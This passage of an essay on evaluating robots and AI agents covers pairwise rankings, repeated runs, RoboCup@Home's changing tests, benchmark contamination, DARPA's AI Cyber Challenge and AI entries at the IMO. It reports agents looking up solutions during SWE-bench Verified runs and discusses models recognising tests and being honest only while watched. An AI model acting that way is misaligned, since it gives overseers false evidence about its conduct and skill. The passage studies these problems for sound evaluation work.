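4. The evaluator gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, said which one they preferred, and explained why.

The two runs in a pair had to use the same room, task and objects, but these could change from one pair to the next. As in RoboCup@Home, competitors do much of the judging. A laboratory earns one comparison of its own policy for each comparison it runs. Hiding the policies' identities prevented evaluators from favouring their own.

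To turn the preferences into a ranking, Atreya and colleagues started from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength and estimates the strengths that best fit the results:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the strengths a and b are equal, the probability is 50%, and if a is larger by 1, it is 73%. They then added terms for task difficulty, because two policies are hard to tell apart on a task that is trivial or impossible for both.

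The evaluators made 612 comparisons. To check the ranking, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. They then ranked all seven policies by average progress. The ranking from the pairwise comparisons was closer to this reference than one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

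The result is encouraging, but the check favoured the new method. The reference ranking used the same tasks as the pairs and included the same runs, while the conventional test used different tasks. Preferences show only which policy is better, and the best of seven may still fail most of the time, so the progress scores remain necessary. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that free choice of tasks makes it hard to change one condition at a time, for example to test whether the camera angle makes a policy fail. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a later system, repeats this criticism. Because robot runs are expensive, it proposes using them on the pairs whose order is still uncertain.

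Pairing would also suit LLM agents that work on live websites, which change from day to day. An evaluator could give two agents the same task within a few minutes of each other and hide their names from whoever judges the results.

On a fixed benchmark, pairing means comparing two agents task by task, as *MARO* (2026) does on the advice of the statistician Evan Miller. Suppose agent A solves 60 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 66. If A alone solves two tasks and B alone solves eight, a split at least that uneven would happen by luck about 11% of the time. If A alone solves 22 and B alone solves 28, it would happen about 48% of the time. B leads by six points in both cases, but the first case is much better evidence that B is the stronger agent.

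### What more runs can't fix

Evaluators of software agents can repeat their tests far more often than robot leagues can. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that real attempts take time, equipment and often people to supervise and reset the robot, and that a failure may break something. At seven minutes each, the 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues would occupy one robot continuously for more than nine months, while software runs can be done in parallel.

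But repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. If each task has m runs, the total N is worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent runs. Here r measures how alike the results for one task are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different tasks) to 1 (always identical). For one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview, their figures imply an r of about 0.5. At that value, 1,000 runs made up of 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks are worth only about 39 independent runs. Two attempts at each of 500 tasks are worth about 667. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent will do on new work should therefore add tasks before adding many repetitions. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) did the opposite and ran each combination of agent and model 52 times on a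 single task, which is a good way to study variation but can't show how an agent does on other tasks.

Repetition also doesn't correct an error that affects every run. In the expense task, a model called Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs, which suggests that it failed for the same reason each time. More runs would confirm the failure but not explain it. If a benchmark's tests accept a wrong answer, more runs will narrow the confidence interval around the inflated score without correcting the score.

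Rare but severe failures are even harder to measure. If an agent completes n runs without a certain kind of failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, so after 300 clean runs it could be 1%. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database once in 10,000 runs on average. An evaluator who makes 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of seeing this. A company that uses the agent 100,000 times a month should expect it about ten times a month. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 clean runs.

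That many runs may be feasible in software, but they help only if the tasks include whatever triggers the failure. If the agent deletes a database only when two customers have the same name, and no task contains such a pair, even 30,000 runs won't reveal the problem. The robot leagues have never had enough runs to estimate such risks, so they inspect every robot beforehand and put a referee within reach of the emergency button. The closest equivalent for an agent is to deliberately create dangerous situations in a copy of the system, where a deletion does no harm, and to require a person's approval before the agent can delete anything real.

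## What do changing, unseen tests measure that a static benchmark misses?

People want a household robot to work in their own home and an LLM agent to do next month's tasks. A static benchmark shows how well a system does on tasks that its developers may have studied for years. If the system scores lower on comparable new tasks, part of its old score probably came from preparing for the old ones. RoboCup@Home has changed its tests every year to make such preparation less useful.

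### A home that nobody has mapped

Hart and colleagues call uncertainty a key part of the competition and provide no standard scenario. Teams don't learn the room names or where objects belong until the setup days at the venue. The competition usually has two arenas, which may differ, and a robot must be ready to perform any task in either.

The arena can also change after the teams have mapped it. Organisers may turn a couch or shift a table between tests, and a chair or door may move slightly even during a test, but walls stay in place and furniture stays in its room. A robot that relies on the table's stored position may put a cup down on the table's edge, while one that looks for the table first should be able to place the cup safely.

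The test objects vary in how familiar they are to the teams. Teams can buy four objects anywhere in the world and train on them at home: a can of Red Bull, a box of Colgate toothpaste, a solved Rubik's cube and a red tube of Pringles. The organisers buy others locally, and teams first see these on the first setup day. Teams may borrow up to five training objects at a time, for an hour at most. Other objects are similar to the listed ones, such as an apple of another colour, and some are completely unknown. If a robot picks up the Pringles but not the local biscuits, its gripper probably works and its recognition depends on long training.

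When the league introduced the General Purpose Service Robot test in 2010, a program generated the spoken commands by filling in templates that teams had not seen. Matamoros and colleagues report that the committee later concluded that robots were failing mainly at interpreting the words, and gave teams an official command generator in 2016. They complain that natural language was not properly tested because the commands came from such generators and the operators came from the teams. The LLM that now rewords each command addresses part of this problem, but it still starts from a generated sentence.

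The league has also made learning people's names easier and later harder again. Until 2008 robots had to learn names on the spot, which was very difficult because participants came from many countries. The league introduced a standard list of names in 2009, according to Iocchi and colleagues. For the 2026 reception test, RoboCup@Home dropped the fixed list, so a guest may now have any English name.

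The restaurant test gives teams the least chance to prepare. As in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, the robot has to find its way through a place its team hasn't mapped. The organisers reveal the restaurant only when the test starts, real customers may be eating there, and teams have to assume there will be no wireless network or power socket. The University of Bonn reports that robots delivered orders in an unfamiliar restaurant at the German Open in Cologne in March 2026.

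### Following a person, 2007 to 2012

The "Follow me" test shows how the league made one task harder without changing its purpose. The robot simply has to follow a walking person. Holz and colleagues describe what changed each year:

| Year | Whom the robot followed | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A guide, who could wear special markers in the first phase | The basic task, with no disturbances |
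| 2008 | Someone the robot already knew, without markers | A race against another robot |
| 2009 | A referee, after one minute of calibration | Crossing routes, so the two robots had to avoid each other |
| 2010 | A referee, outside the arena | A public place with no map |
| 2011 | The same | People walked in between, and the guide disappeared and came back with someone else |
| 2012 | The same, through a crowd | Someone stopped in between, and the route included an elevator |

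Most of these changes removed a shortcut. In 2008 a robot could still follow the colour of a teammate's shirt. Teams also used laser scanners to detect legs, but in 2011 a robot that followed any nearby pair of legs could leave with the wrong person. The elevator prevented a robot from staying behind its guide the whole way, because whoever enters last has to leave first. As of 2014, according to Holz and colleagues, no team had completed the 2012 version without a failure, although the route was at most 100 metres long.

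The scores alone would give a misleading history. From 2008 to 2011 the best finalist scored 100% in person tracking every year, even though the task kept getting harder. In 2012 the best score fell to 62%, and the finalists' average fell from 76% to 33%. Iocchi and colleagues say the committee had deliberately made the task harder by letting many people into the test area, so the robots had probably not become worse at following people.

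In 2007 the league also ran each test in two phases, which made it possible to measure how much a robot depended on preparation. In the first, a team could use its own objects, markers or a teammate who knew the robot. In the second, an independent referee operated the robot with official objects and no simplifications. A robot with a general solution could score in both, so the gap between its scores indicated how much it relied on the special arrangements. The league dropped the first phase in 2008 because most teams had found general solutions. An evaluator could similarly test an LLM agent on tasks that its developer has had time to study, then on new ones of the same kind.

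### When to make a test harder

The committee used the yearly skill scores to decide what to change. Holz and colleagues give three rules:

1. If a skill has a high score, make it harder next year.
2. If it has a low score, leave the difficulty unchanged.
3. If teams haven't developed it at all, make it mandatory and give it more points in more phases.

The league followed the third rule with gestures, which teams ignored until the tests required them. It followed the first with mapping. The best finalist scored 100% on mapping in 2009, when the shopping test took place in the competition arena. In 2010 the organisers moved the test to a real shop in a nearby mall, and the best score fell to 21%. The object recognition score fell to 6% the same year, after the league added objects and unfamiliar places. The committee then applied the second rule and didn't make object recognition harder in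 2011, and the score rose to 35%.

These are the best finalist scores, in per cent, for four of the skills, from Iocchi and colleagues. The last row gives the standard deviation of the best scores across all skills, which is larger when those scores differ more.

| Skill | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | 100 | 100 | 21 | 33 | 10 | 26 | 97 |
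| Object recognition | 29 | 39 | 6 | 35 | 56 | 37 | 97 |
| Object manipulation | 3 | 48 | 29 | 49 | 73 | 45 | 93 |
| Person tracking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 51 | 73 |
| Standard deviation, all skills | 41.3 | 34.8 | 22.1 | 25.1 | 26.8 | 9.4 | 19.9 |

Iocchi and colleagues take the smaller spread as evidence that teams were building more balanced robots. That is partly right, but the committee's changes to the tests also reduce the spread. When the committee makes mapping harder and the mapping score falls from 100% to 21%, the scores move closer together even if no robot has changed. The best scores for different skills may also come from different teams, so they don't show that any single robot was balanced.

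The finalists' average scores are better evidence, since their standard deviation across skills also fell, from 27.3 in 2008 to 13.3 in 2014. The improvement in weak skills is even more convincing, because a harder test can't explain it. The best manipulation score rose from 3% to 93% while the tasks became harder. But the finalists averaged only 27% on manipulation in 2014, so most of them had not become very good at it.

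The committee couldn't measure difficulty before an event, so its members judged whether a change would make a skill harder to demonstrate. These judgments are enough to rank two versions of a test by difficulty, but they can't establish that one is 20% harder than the other.

### Leaks and ceilings

Developers train LLMs on much of the public internet, so a public benchmark's questions and answers can end up in the training data, which is called contamination. The model may then recall a solution instead of working it out. This has much the same effect as looking up the solution during a run, which NIST found agents doing on SWE-bench Verified.

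*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares the same agent's results on old and new bug-fixing tasks. OpenHands, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved about 43% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark, but only 19% of the newer ones. Contamination may account for some of the gap. But the new tasks may also have been harder, since they came from many more software projects and people had screened the old benchmark for unclear or unfair tasks.

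Static benchmarks also reach a ceiling. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 (Chollet et al., *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026 (ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many subjects, are further from the ceiling. The best score was 8% in Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

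These gains are far too large to be measurement noise and reflect real progress. But when two models score around 96%, the test can hardly separate them, and faulty questions may account for much of the remaining error. *VABAR* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in robotics, where very successful systems have recently saturated many of the older simulated tests of robot arms. Most of those tests involve picking up household objects and putting them down.

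A new version doesn't stay hard for long either. Leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared in March 2026, but by November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, though only when using its developer's own memory features. Scores on RoboCup@Home's mapping test, by comparison, took four years to return from 21% to nearly full marks.

### Models that notice the test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. For a random pair of one test item and one real-use item, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test item the higher rating about 83% of the time. The human comparison group did so 92% of the time, and guessing would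 give 50%.

The experiment shows that models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that they act on the difference unprompted. The ability to recognise a test matters most for tests of conduct. A model that recognises a coding test still has to write working code, but one that recognises an honesty test can pass by being honest only during the test.

New tasks help only a little with this problem. Replacing benchmark questions that a model saw in training removes one clue, but a new task can still look artificial if, for example, it involves a fictional company whose only three employees all have secrets. The robot league's restaurant suggests a better approach, because real customers and furniture make the surroundings realistic even though everyone there knows it is a competition. For an LLM agent, the equivalent would be to build tests from real tasks and files, with private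 details removed.

### What changing the test costs

The main drawback of changing the tests is that scores from different years aren't comparable, as Matamoros and colleagues noted in their review of the league. In 2010 the average of the best skill scores fell from 61.5% to 41.6%. Iocchi and colleagues, who knew what they had changed, attribute the drop to the new rules. An outsider who saw only the two averages might have concluded that household robots were getting worse.

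Matamoros and colleagues say that teams often "panic and complain" about next year's changes, especially when a task looks too hard or time is short. Changing tasks too quickly may make teams lose interest, while changing them too slowly may stall progress. They suggest a long-term plan of tasks, detailed for the first few years and vaguer after that, which the league would adjust as teams improve.

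The league already separates the rules from the specific test. When Rügemer announced the 2026 rulebook, he wrote that no further major changes were planned, although scores might still be updated. Teams therefore knew early what kinds of task to expect, but not which table or words they would face.

DARPA kept more of its Robotics Challenge open, and the tasks became easier. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* compares the 2012 plan with the 2015 Finals. Under the plan, robots had to climb a ladder, reconnect a hose and break through a concrete wall. In the Finals, they climbed four stairs and cut a small hole in a wall, and a surprise task replaced the hose task. According to the article, only one of the eight planned tasks survived intact.

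Some of this was sensible, because a test that every robot fails can't rank them. RoboCup@Home's second rule also avoids making a weak skill harder. But organisers who can ease a task after watching the competitors can also make a disappointing field look more successful. The surprise task raises a smaller fairness problem, because it changed from a switch on the first day to a plug on the second, so a team's two attempts covered different tasks.

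A secret test is also harder to check than a public benchmark, where one of the many users will probably find a wrong answer. A faulty task in a secret test may lower every score without anybody noticing. RoboCup@Home's public command generator reduces this risk, because anyone can report a nonsensical template without seeing the day's commands. The restaurant test has no such check, so a team can't report that an aisle is too narrow until its robot gets stuck.

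### Running last year's test again

One way to keep results comparable is to give each new system the old test as well as the new one. The International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT), which has held a yearly competition for speech and translation software since 2004, does this with "regression tests" that reuse the test sets of earlier years. Iocchi and colleagues single out these tests as a protection against systems that fit one test too closely.

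Suppose last year's best system scored 80% on the old test, and this year's best scores 60% on the new one. If this year's system also scores 90% on the old test, the fall of 20 points has two parts:

60 − 80 = (90 − 80) + (60 − 90)

The first bracket is the progress between the two systems, a gain of 10 points. The second is the effect of the new test on this year's system, a loss of 30 points. Separating the two effects requires the extra run.

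In 2013 one of the IWSLT tasks was to transcribe TED talks. The measure was the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

The competitors transcribed a new set of talks and two older sets. Slides from IWSLT give the error rates of several English systems, including these five. The older sets are averaged here:

| System | New talks | Average of the two older sets |
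|---|---|---|
| RWTH | 16.0% | 10.8% |
| NAIST | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| UEDIN | 22.1% | 10.9% |
| FBK | 23.2% | 14.9% |
| PRKE-IOIT | 27.2% | 15.4% |

Every system made more errors on the new talks. RWTH and UEDIN were practically equal on the old talks, but UEDIN was six points worse on the new ones. Anyone comparing them only on the old talks would have missed this difference. We can't tell from the error rates alone whether UEDIN had fitted its system more closely to the earlier talks or the new talks contained something it handled badly, such as unfamiliar accents.

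An old test can link one year's results to the next only while its answers stay out of the training data. WIT3's *IWSLT 2013* (2013), a page of the repository that distributed the talks, released the reference translations of the 2011 and 2012 sets for two language pairs. The organisers replaced those sets with a newer one for the next comparison. *Report on the 11th IWSLT evaluation campaign* (Cettolo, 2014) records that participants in 2014 also submitted results on the 2013 test.

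Robot leagues can do this only in part. The robot that won in 2007 can't take the 2012 test if its team has dismantled it. But the league could keep one task unchanged for a few years, though this would use some arena time. Software evaluators can also run an archived model on new tasks, if its developer still makes it available.

### Saying what will change

Another remedy is to specify how the test may vary. In the 2026 Mobile Manipulation Track described by PAL Robotics, each robot starts from the same place in a small arena, and only the positions of two tables and the objects on them change between runs. This makes a failure easier to explain than one in an unfamiliar restaurant.

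VABAR, the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, applies the idea to simulated factory work. Its six tasks include hanging tools, meshing gears and plugging in a USB-C cable. For each task, Xie and colleagues list what can vary, such as the port's position and the connector's angle, and define two levels of difficulty. They fix the random seeds, which determine the random draws, so that other researchers can generate the same cases. When they extend the ranges of variation, they plan to give the new benchmark a version number so that readers don't compare its results with old ones.

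The difficulty levels show where a system stops working. A hand-coded program plugged in the cable in 86.7% of the easier cases but only 30.0% of the harder ones, while its success rate with gears fell only from 100% to 90%. A single average would have hidden this difference.

VABAR's results also show that a list of variations written in advance can miss an important one. The human-written program for laying a cable around pegs succeeded in 46.7% of cases at both levels in one simulator. In a second simulator, which differed in lighting, textures and the details of the robot and objects, it succeeded in 50.0% at the easier level and 5.0% at the harder one. At the harder level, the unlisted change of simulator mattered much more than the listed variations. RoboCup@Home's unspecified apartment is better at exposing such surprises, but their causes are harder to identify there. An evaluator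 could use listed variations for most tasks and keep a few tasks completely unfamiliar.

### Private tasks

Evaluators can also keep some tasks private. If the public and private tasks come from the same source, a model that does much better on the public ones has probably benefited from seeing them. But the gap has to be large. If a model solves 80 of 100 public tasks and 70 of 100 private ones, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 12 points either way, so luck could explain all of it.

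A private test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time an evaluator tests a model through its developer's servers, the developer could in principle record the tasks. Even if it doesn't, it can submit many versions and keep whichever scores best, which gradually fits the model to the private set. Limiting submissions slows this, and replacing some tasks each year limits the damage.

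An evaluator could guard against faulty secret tasks by letting a second organisation inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. It could also test them with a reference solution. Xie and colleagues supply one for each VABAR task, a human-written program that uses the same skills and controls available to one of the agents they test. If the program sometimes completes a task, the task isn't impossible. Evaluators could publish the reference solution's success rate without revealing the solution, and release old tasks once they have replaced them.

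### Do new tasks change the ranking?

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) renews its tasks by automatically collecting recent bug reports from public software projects. The researchers compare each task's date with each model's release date to mark results that contamination could have affected. They ran every model five times on tasks from January and February 2025 and on tasks from March and April.

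DeepSeek's models ranked highest among the openly available models on both sets of new tasks and on the old SWE-bench Verified. Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later set than on the earlier one. Two months is a short gap, though, and a model released after a task was posted could have been trained on it.

Changing the difficulty in VABAR also left the order of the systems almost unchanged. The human-written programs came first in all 12 combinations of task and level. GaP, an agent with a library of robot skills, beat Claude Code without that library in 11 and tied with it in the twelfth. But the margins changed a lot. On the cable insertion task, the human-written program led GaP by 50 points at the easier level and by less than seven at the harder one.

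In all these cases, including the speech competition, new or harder tasks changed the systems' scores much more than their ranking. If that holds more widely, an old benchmark may still be a fair guide to which of two systems is better, even when it greatly overstates how well either will do on new work. UEDIN's result shows why this can't be relied on for any particular pair.

### What static benchmarks still do better

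A static benchmark is the simplest way to compare systems that different people tested at different times. A laboratory in Seoul can run the same tasks that one in Bonn ran a year earlier, and they can compare results task by task without either having to ship a robot. Over the years, many people use the same tasks and find mistakes that the designers missed.

Developers also need fixed tests. If a new version of an agent fails a task that the old version always passed, the developer has probably broken something and can look for the cause. If the tasks change every time, a lower score might just mean that the new tasks were harder.

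A leaked answer can raise a model's score but is unlikely to lower it, so a high score on an old public benchmark may come partly from memory. A low score is still good evidence of weakness, as long as the tests accept correct work. An evaluator with little money could first use an old benchmark to eliminate the weakest agents and save the new tasks for the rest.

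## What happened when LLM systems entered live, judged competitions?

In August 2023, nearly two years after the Subterranean Challenge ended, DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for software instead of robots. Each team built a system that used LLMs to find and repair security flaws in open-source programs. The systems ran live and without human help, on tasks they had not seen before and under published rules, much as robots do in a refereed competition. AI companies also began entering contests designed for people, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the rules for AI entries were much less clear.

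### 143 hours without human help

Forty-two teams entered the AI Cyber Challenge and seven reached the final in the summer of 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the teams' code and the organisers' database. They include members of the winning team and of the company that ran the event, so they had unusually good access but aren't neutral.

Each system ran for about 143 hours and received 53 tasks based on real software, 48 of which counted towards the score. A team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on LLMs. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, reports that the rules prohibited human interaction.

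The organisers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws themselves so that the LLMs couldn't have seen the answers in training. They modelled these flaws on old ones. Eight tasks had no planted flaw, but a system could still score on them by finding a real flaw that nobody had known about. Some tasks came with a warning from another program, and the system had to judge whether the warning was right.

### Points for saving a developer's time

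Systems could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| An input that makes the program crash, which proves the flaw exists | 2 |
| A patch that repairs the flaw | 6 |
| A correct verdict on a warning | 1 |
| A "bundle" that links the findings about one flaw | 7, or a deduction if a link is wrong |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the points reflect how much of a developer's time a submission saves or wastes. The first three kinds also lost value steadily, falling to half by the task's deadline, so a patch submitted halfway through was worth 4.5 points.

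For wrong submissions, the organisers multiplied a system's total on each task by a factor that DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines as

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions on that task that were accurate. At 90% accuracy a system loses almost nothing, at 50% it loses 6%, and at 40% it loses 13%.

DARPA intended this to discourage guessing, but the formula is quite lenient. Suppose a system has made five accurate and five inaccurate submissions on a task, worth 30 points before the penalty and 28.1 after it. Another patch worth the full six points would raise the score to 34.5 if it is right and lower it to 27.3 if it is wrong. Submitting the patch therefore raises the expected score if it has more than about an 11% chance of being right. At that threshold, a developer would have to review about eight bad patches for each good one,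 and would probably stop reading them.

Even so, the accuracy penalty decided second place. Theori, a company with researchers in the US and South Korea, had 227.0 points before the penalty, and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori lost 16.3 points and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, so Theori came third and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Only 32% of Theori's patches were correct, though Zhang and colleagues found most of the wrong ones came in bursts on one or two tasks.

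The organisers also had to decide which submissions to count as inaccurate. A patch that broke the program's normal functions earned nothing but didn't reduce accuracy, because developers often revise a patch after a failed test. A second patch for the same flaw reduced accuracy, but a second crash-causing input didn't.

The final rulings on duplicates came in June 2025, weeks before the final. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas (2025) says the team 42-b3yond-6ug responded by adding two components just to decide which patches to submit. The team finished them so close to the deadline that testing was "a nightmare". It later lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how its system submitted patches, although the late change may not have caused the bug.

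### Rivals supplied the tests

The organisers judged patches after the deadline. To earn points, a patch had to stop every crash that any team or the organisers had produced for that flaw, and the program still had to pass its functional tests. If a team's patch blocked only the input that team had found, a rival's input could expose the weakness. The test therefore became stricter as competitors improved, unlike a stored set of tests. But if only one team found a flaw, its patch was tested only against that team's inputs and the organisers' own.

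The rules also banned what DARPA calls "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that hide a problem without solving it. For example, if a program releases the same memory twice, a system could stop the crash by removing every instruction that releases memory. As in RoboCup@Home, a general clause prohibited gaming the score. Teams could ask the organisers beforehand whether a strategy was acceptable.

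If the organisers couldn't resolve a dispute during the round, DARPA's leadership could let the teams vote within 24 hours, to avoid any appearance of bias by the organisers. But a vote among rivals has its own bias, since each team may prefer whichever ruling helps it.

Automatic tests still missed many bad patches. After the competition, Zhang and colleagues ran two general-purpose patching agents on the planted flaws and had two experts review the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent. Some patches capped a loop that should never have been endless, and one fixed a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours along the edges. METR found a similar problem when it asked maintainers to review code that had passed tests. Zhang and colleagues say future competitions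 should evaluate whether patches are correct in ways these tests miss.

### The most reliable system won

Team Atlanta, which combined university researchers with engineers from Samsung, won by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether a system kept running:

| Team | Score | Points lost for inaccuracy | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | Failed on every task from one Java project |
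| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | Stalled after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | Stalled after the fourth phase |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 13.5 | Bursts of wrong submissions |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 | Wrong settings for its LLM budget |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | Bug in submitting patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | Main computer ran out of memory |

The most likely reason Trail of Bits and Theori stalled is a single task based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Once built, it needed about a terabyte of disk space, which could crash a system that didn't manage its storage carefully. In the live final, one task could stop a system from attempting the rest, whereas a benchmark that starts each task on a fresh virtual computer would have recorded one failure and continued to the next task.

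The winner, Team Atlanta, came close to failing too. The team writes that its system skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, since such files normally belonged to the testing tools. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names in a final test, so the system might not have patched anything. The team had divided the work among several independent subsystems so that the others could continue if one crashed.

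Zhang and colleagues then tested how hard the tasks were for standard techniques in the laboratory. A conventional method that runs a program on many varied inputs found 34 of the 63 flaws, and Claude Code patched 33 when given the inputs that caused the crashes. They conclude that a system applying these techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

The final was a good test of whether a system could work unattended for six days, which matters to anyone who wants to install one, but it was less useful for judging which team had the best methods. Zhang and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a system missed a flaw because it was too hard to find or because the system had already broken down, since the organisers had designed the logs for monitoring and scoring, not for later analysis. They suggest recording more intermediate results and entering a simple baseline system alongside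 the teams.

The competition also had only one scored round. Its 48 tasks weren't independent, because a crash on the third day affected every later task, so they count as fewer than 48 separate trials. The three unscored practice rounds helped find faults in the systems and the organisers' software, but they don't show how the ranking would vary between finals.

### What did $152 buy?

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A flaw counts if any one system found it, so these figures overstate what a buyer of a single system would get. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%. DARPA also says that teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted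 flaws and 80% of the 54 identified.

At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Some of the improvement is surely real, but the tasks differed, and lkmidas says the semifinal budgets were hundreds of times smaller.

DARPA puts the average cost per competition task at about $152 and compares this with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a success as a crash-causing input, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle, so one repaired flaw could count three times.

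Total spending was $359,000, including $82,000 for LLMs, according to the presentation. At $152 per success, that would pay for about 2,360 successes, but the teams' points can't have come from more than about 800 scoring submissions, even if every one arrived at the last minute and earned the minimum. DARPA probably counted duplicates, and Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 crash-causing inputs for a single flaw. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that somebody patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. That overstates the spending by a single system, because seven teams were often working on the same flaw, but it is closer to what a software maintainer would want to know.

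The scores also contain some double counting. Bundles accounted for 317 of the 1,227 points, about a quarter. Most of them linked a patch to the crash it was meant to stop, and a system that creates a patch from a crash already has that link.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. A benchmark with a fixed list of answers would not have counted them.

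### Who graded the mathematics?

School students at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) attempt six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Coordinators grade the proofs. vEnhance (2025), who was a coordinator, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that coordinators set a marking scheme for each problem before the exam. Afterwards, the leaders of each country's team also see their students' solutions and have a say in the marks.

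In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Five students solved all six. Google's model worked in ordinary language within the time limit. A year earlier, its systems had needed two to three days, and experts had to translate the problems for them.

Google and OpenAI used different graders. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, write that IMO coordinators graded Google's entry by the same criteria as the students' work. OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, that its model followed the students'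 rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet.

The two companies also disagreed about when to announce. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that OpenAI published its result right after the closing ceremony, while Google waited until the following Monday. Willison quotes Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief, as saying that the IMO board had originally asked companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that his company had spoken to a board member before publishing.

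Some people at the event objected to the word "official". One coordinator, quoted in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. This marking lacked the confidential marking schemes and discussion that keep students' marks consistent. sragavan99 (2025), in *IMO 2025*, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" and wants an arbiter outside the AI companies to set the conditions.

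The marks are probably right. Both companies published their proofs, and readers who checked some of them found those complete. A complete proof is also fairly easy to mark, so the formal procedure matters most when a proof has gaps and deserves partial credit.

The conditions are much harder to check afterwards. IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed Google's 35 points, but Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes him as saying the IMO couldn't validate the methods, including the computing power used and any human involvement. A company could generate many proofs and submit the best, which a student can't do. Google gave its model a collection of good solutions and general tips for olympiad problems. Students prepare with similar material, but they can't bring it into the exam.

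The published results include students who score zero, but a company could try the problems privately and say nothing if its model did badly. Without advance registration, nobody can tell how many attempts went unreported.

The live contest provided a comparison with humans and new problems that no model could have memorised, but there were only six. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved. We would have learned much more from a problem of intermediate difficulty.

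### Rules for the next olympiads

The International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, learned from the dispute within days. Its committee met in Bolivia that July, and its minutes (IOI, 2025) mention the "immense backlash" at the mathematical olympiad. One AI company competed on site and two took part remotely, starting an hour after the students.

The committee drafted wording that let the company on site say staff had verified that its entry ran without meaningful human interaction. The remote companies had to state that nobody had supervised them for such interaction. All of the companies had to wait until a week after the start of the closing ceremony to publish, and the committee asked them to disclose any human interaction in as much detail as possible. This solution took little effort because only one entry needed supervision, and readers could still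 tell which claims rested on trust.

The arrangement had its own weaknesses. The companies paid the organisers substantial sums, and IOI's *IC 2026 Feb minutes* (2026) record complaints about transparency. They also record that the committee planned to discuss a "more proper and formal" AI contest.

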